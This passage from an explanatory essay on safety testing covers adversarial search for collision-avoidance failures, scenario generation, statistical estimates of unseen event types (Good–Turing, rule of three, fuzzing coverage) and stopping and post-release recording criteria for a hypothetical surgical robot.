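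Some of the three-aircraft failures came from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Each aircraft could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then followed the same climb rate while they converged. The development team already knew about this problem, so it is a good sign that the search found it without any hint.

The researchers began with positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then searched for failures. The results therefore show how failures can happen, but these percentages are not accident rates. The results also don't show that the other 82 two-aircraft encounters were safe, since the program might have missed a failure.

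Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which only one of two systems failed. They searched 27,000 paths for each kind of failure and found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that the older system, TCAS, avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Some of the ACAS X failures revealed a drawback of its later alerts. Waiting reduces unnecessary alerts, but it can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Whether the designers should change the timing of the alerts depends on how often such encounters happen and how they weigh an unnecessary alert against a near collision.

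### Scenario generators and coverage

Language models can also generate difficult situations. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two small models on a laptop to test a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model writes a layout, the other criticises it, and the simulator runs the revised version. The program then either varies a layout that caused trouble or prompts for a new one.

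Hodge and colleagues compared layouts from language models with layouts from two random generators, using 512 layouts per method and 50 runs per layout. The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of runs on the two sets of random layouts. It completed a smaller share of runs, and collided more often, on the language models' layouts. But the language models explored less of the space. They usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, arranged the obstacles in patterns such as circles and blocking lines, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. Hodge and colleagues recommend using random layouts for breadth and language models for difficult cases, but acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage.

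*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage against a fixed list of 95 types of traffic conflict, taken from a large study of human drivers. People labelled a small set of driving clips, and a vision-language model trained on those labels then labelled many more. A smaller model learned to predict the labels from data that the car's software already produces. A company could use this model to find out, with little extra computation, which of the 95 types its cars have rarely met. But because the list came from human driving, it may omit mistakes that only an automated car would make.

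*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) examines more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, taken from recorded traffic. It reports that 100% coverage is possible under certain conditions, but this means that the scenarios cover what is in the recordings and doesn't show how completely the recordings cover real traffic.

### Harm that the search cannot recognise

A search program can only find the kinds of harm that its severity measure covers. The ACAS X tests measured severity by the distance between aircraft, so the search was not directed towards abrupt manoeuvres that injured passengers. If designers measured how close the suturing robot's needle came to an artery, they would find punctures but not stitches so tight that the wound opens a week later.

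Hodge and colleagues' results show that the choice of measure can change how layouts rank. In the layout with the worst overall score, the robot hit 89 obstacles over 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of them. The second worst had 144 collisions but only 2 timeouts. A designer who cared mainly about collisions would rank the second layout as worse.

The simulator also limits what a search can find. The ACAS X tests assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so they could not have reproduced the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS. The choice of encounters also affects the results. In FAA figures that Lee and colleagues quote, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% compared with TCAS on one set of simulated encounters, and by 54% on another.

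Designers can partly make up for these limits by running the search with several severity measures and asking surgeons to watch some ordinary runs. If a harm that none of the measures cover occurs in 3% of runs, a surgeon who watches 100 random runs has about a 95% chance of seeing it. The surgeon will usually miss much rarer harms, and can't see any that the simulator doesn't model.

### Estimating what is missing

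A team that keeps finding new types of event has probably not found them all. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this idea into a number. If *f₁* types have appeared exactly once in *n* reports, then

chance that the next report is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If 30 event types have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 reports, the chance that the next report describes a new type is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%. This estimate comes from setting aside each report in turn and checking whether its type appears in the other 1,999. The type is missing for 30 of the 2,000 reports.

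This chance is per report, not per operation. If the 2,000 reports came from 400,000 operations, a new type would appear in about 1 of 13,000 operations. For a robot already in use, the break-even calculation can use this figure as a rough value for *pₓ*, the probability of an undescribed outcome. The true value could be higher because some events go unreported.

The Chao1 estimator gives an approximate minimum for the number of types still missing. The minimum is about *f₁*²/(2*f₂*), where *f₁* is the number of types that have appeared exactly once and *f₂* is the number that have appeared exactly twice. If 30 types had appeared once and 15 had appeared twice, it would be 900/30 = 30 missing types.

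The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the reports are independent and come from an unchanging mix of events. A software update can change the mix, and duplicate reports are not independent. If the hospital and the manufacturer each reported every incident, no type would appear only once, and the estimate would fall to zero.

The estimate also depends on how finely analysts divide events into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends it to situations that appear in a training set fewer than a chosen number of times. In recordings from wearable sensors, classifying situations by the wearer's activity alone gave 14 situations. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. The share of data in situations with few examples rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell in situations with fewer than five examples.

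Pal and colleagues also got about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they take this as evidence that the method works across fields. The agreement is weak evidence, because fine enough categories would produce a high figure for almost any dataset. Designers should therefore fix their event types before calculating such a figure, and check whether a coarser or finer division would change their decision. Pal and colleagues also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give any situation that never appeared a probability of zero.

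Forecasts of future discoveries are less reliable than the estimate for the next report. If a team collects *t* times as many additional reports as it already has, the Good–Toulmin formula predicts

number of new types = f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), this works well up to a doubling of the sample (*t* = 1) but can become unstable beyond that. At *t* = 3, for example, the formula would subtract 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, from the forecast because of a single type that had appeared 20 times.

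### A test in software

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, in which a program feeds other software vast numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. Each path through the software's code counts as a type. In one test of an image-reading library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had appeared only once. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

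The fuzzer had found no crashes. Böhme counts a crashing path separately from one that doesn't crash, so an input that causes a new kind of crash must follow a new path. This makes the chance of a new path an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of crash. Testers can use this limit to decide whether to continue. After 12 hours, they could expect a new path about every minute and a half, and after 24 hours, about every 15 minutes.

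The estimates of the total number of paths were less accurate. At 12 hours, Böhme's formula put the fuzzer's coverage at 77.6%, which implies a total of about 6,400 paths. At 24 hours, it gave 97.9%, which implies about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The first estimate was too high and the second too low. A team that stopped after a day because the formula gave 98% coverage would have overestimated its coverage.

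Fuzzers also concentrate on inputs similar to those that worked before instead of sampling at random, so discoveries can come in bursts. Fifteen minutes into the test, the fuzzer had run 83.3% of the code, compared with the 71.7% forecast five minutes earlier. Böhme also notes that the estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can produce. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) points out that nobody can work out from the code alone how much of a real program is reachable, and proposes ways to check how reliable these estimators are.

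### The rule of three

Sometimes a test ends without any harm at all. If each trial has probability *p* of harm, *n* independent trials all end safely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

upper limit on p = 3 / n

If a suturing robot completes *n* operations without a serious injury, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate at about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such operations, the designers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. To support a limit of one in a million, they would need 3 million operations without one. A single serious injury during the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

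The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble future use, and that somebody notices every harm. If surgeons tried the robot only on healthy patients, the limit would not apply to frail ones. If staff noticed only one in six injuries, the limit would rise to 18/*n*.

For cars, the amount of driving needed soon becomes impractical. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers have one fatal accident in about 2.5 to 50 million hours. By the rule of three, an automated car would need to drive 7.5 to 150 million hours without a fatal accident to show that it was at least as safe. A thousand cars driving day and night would take between 10 months and 17 years. Counting injuries instead of deaths reduces the data needed about a hundredfold, but a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if automated cars' accidents are fatal as often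 as human drivers' are.

Engineers can also divide the problem into parts. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives an example in which a car meets fewer than 0.01 obstacles per kilometre and misjudges fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, or less than one error per 100,000 km. Confirming this rate by testing the whole car would take 300,000 km of driving without an error. Testing the parts would take about 3,000 obstacles without an error, plus enough driving to measure how often obstacles occur. The reduction in testing depends on the test obstacles being like those on the road. If all 3,000 images came from clear days, for example, engineers could not use the result to estimate how often the car misjudges obstacles in fog.

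### Unknown hazardous scenarios

The standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022) covers cars that can cause harm even when every part works as designed. It divides driving scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Area 3 contains the unknown hazardous scenarios. When testers discover one, it moves to area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, and engineers can then try to make it safe.

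According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario "sufficiently small". One test target ISO suggests is a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The rule of three applies to this kind of result.

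Finding scenarios one at a time works well only if a few of them cause most of the risk. Suppose 10 unknown scenarios each occur once in 100,000 km. Together they occur once in 10,000 km, and fixing one reduces the total by 10%. With 1,000 scenarios that each occur once in 10 million km, the total is the same, but fixing one reduces it by only 0.1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that in cases like the second, finding enough unknown hazards before release may cost too much, even if all the available evidence looks good.

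Engineers can tell which case they are in by tracking how quickly discoveries slow down. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), by the reliability consultancy JHP, describes a German project in which JHP applied a statistical method from reliability engineering to unidentified driving scenarios. JHP lists the Crow-AMSAA model among its tools for the project. This model assumes that the number of problems found by time *t* is proportional to *t* raised to a power *β*.

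In an invented example, a team finds 20 hazardous scenarios in the first 1,000 hours of testing and has found 40 after 4,000 hours. Quadrupling the testing doubled the total, so *β* is 0.5. The team is now finding new scenarios at a rate of *β* × 40/4,000 per hour, or one every 200 hours. If *β* were close to 1, discoveries would hardly be slowing, and the team would have little reason to think it had found most of the hazardous scenarios.

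### Why these limits do not limit cost

Good–Turing and the rule of three bound how often unseen outcomes may happen, but they don't measure how bad those outcomes would be. Even if the chance of an unseen outcome is below one in a million, its expected cost could be any amount, because a large enough cost can make up for any probability above zero.

For machines, it is probably too optimistic to assume that unseen events are about as bad as the ones on record. Severe accidents tend to be rarer than minor ones, so a list compiled from experience is more likely to omit the severe ones. *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (2015) explains why a similar assumption fails in databases, where the value of a missing item may be related to how likely it was to be missing.

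Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that weights each situation by the cost of its consequences. This would solve the problem if someone could supply those costs, but few people, if any, have examined the situations.

Designers therefore need a separate limit on cost. If an unseen outcome can do no worse than kill one patient, and a death counts as 11,000 days, then after *n* operations without an unseen harmful outcome, the expected cost is at most

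(3/n) × 11,000 days per operation

The designers would need 330,000 operations to bring this below 0.1 days. If a faulty software update could kill 1,000 patients before anyone withdrew it, they would need 330 million. Releasing each update to a few hospitals first would do far more than extra testing, because it would limit how many patients a fault could affect.

### When to stop

No test can show that the list of outcomes is complete, so "we stopped finding things" is a weak reason to stop. The designers of the suturing robot could defend a decision to stop if all of these conditions held:

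1. For every event type whose plausible risk exceeds a limit set in advance, they have changed the design or can explain why they accept the risk.
2. The next study would cost more than its information is worth.
3. At least two search methods, with different severity measures, now find new types above the harm threshold more slowly than a rate set in advance.
4. The version they plan to release has completed enough trials to support the injury rate they claim.
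5. They have limited the damage that an unseen outcome could do, for example by releasing the robot in stages.

The team should set the limits in advance, because a team that can choose when to stop will eventually get a good result by luck. Suppose the robot's true injury rate is 1 in 1,000, and the team wants 3,000 operations without an injury. A single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time. If the team starts again after each failure without making the robot safer, it has about a 40% chance of success within ten attempts. The team should therefore report every attempt. After a repair, it can begin a new count, but it should explain why it expects the repair to work.

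The conditions also conflict with ordinary project management, in which testing stops when the money runs out. If testing is still revealing new outcomes quickly at that point, the designers don't have evidence that the robot is ready for general use, and they have good reason to restrict it to simpler operations or keep a surgeon closely involved.

The second condition could let designers avoid testing by assigning low costs to harm, since manufacturers pay for testing and patients bear most of the harm. The calculation should therefore use costs obtained from patients and surgeons, and someone outside the company should be able to check it.

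### What to record after release

The first years of use will produce far more operations than any trial. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a chapter on this phase, which includes how to evaluate and resolve problems found in the field. Records from this phase have to contain more than accidents to be useful for estimating risk.

| What to record | Why designers need it |
|---|---|
| Every operation, with the type of surgery and the software version | Without a count of uneventful operations, nobody can calculate a rate |
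| Every stop, takeover by the surgeon and near miss | These are more common than injuries and can reveal a new event type earlier |
| Sensor data from before and after each event | Analysts can replay the event and reclassify it |
| A plain description, written before anyone chooses a category | A new type can disappear into an old category |
| The patient's condition some weeks later | Tight stitches and infections may not show in theatre |
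| A shared number for all reports of one incident | Duplicates make new types look less likely than they are |

Surgical robots' existing accident records lack several of these, including a reliable count of procedures.

The manufacturer should also decide before release what will trigger action. After the first report of a new event type above the harm threshold, it could immediately review the event, ask patients and surgeons about its cost, and re-rank what to study next. If new types appeared faster than predicted from the tests, the manufacturer could stop supplying the robot to more hospitals until it understood why.
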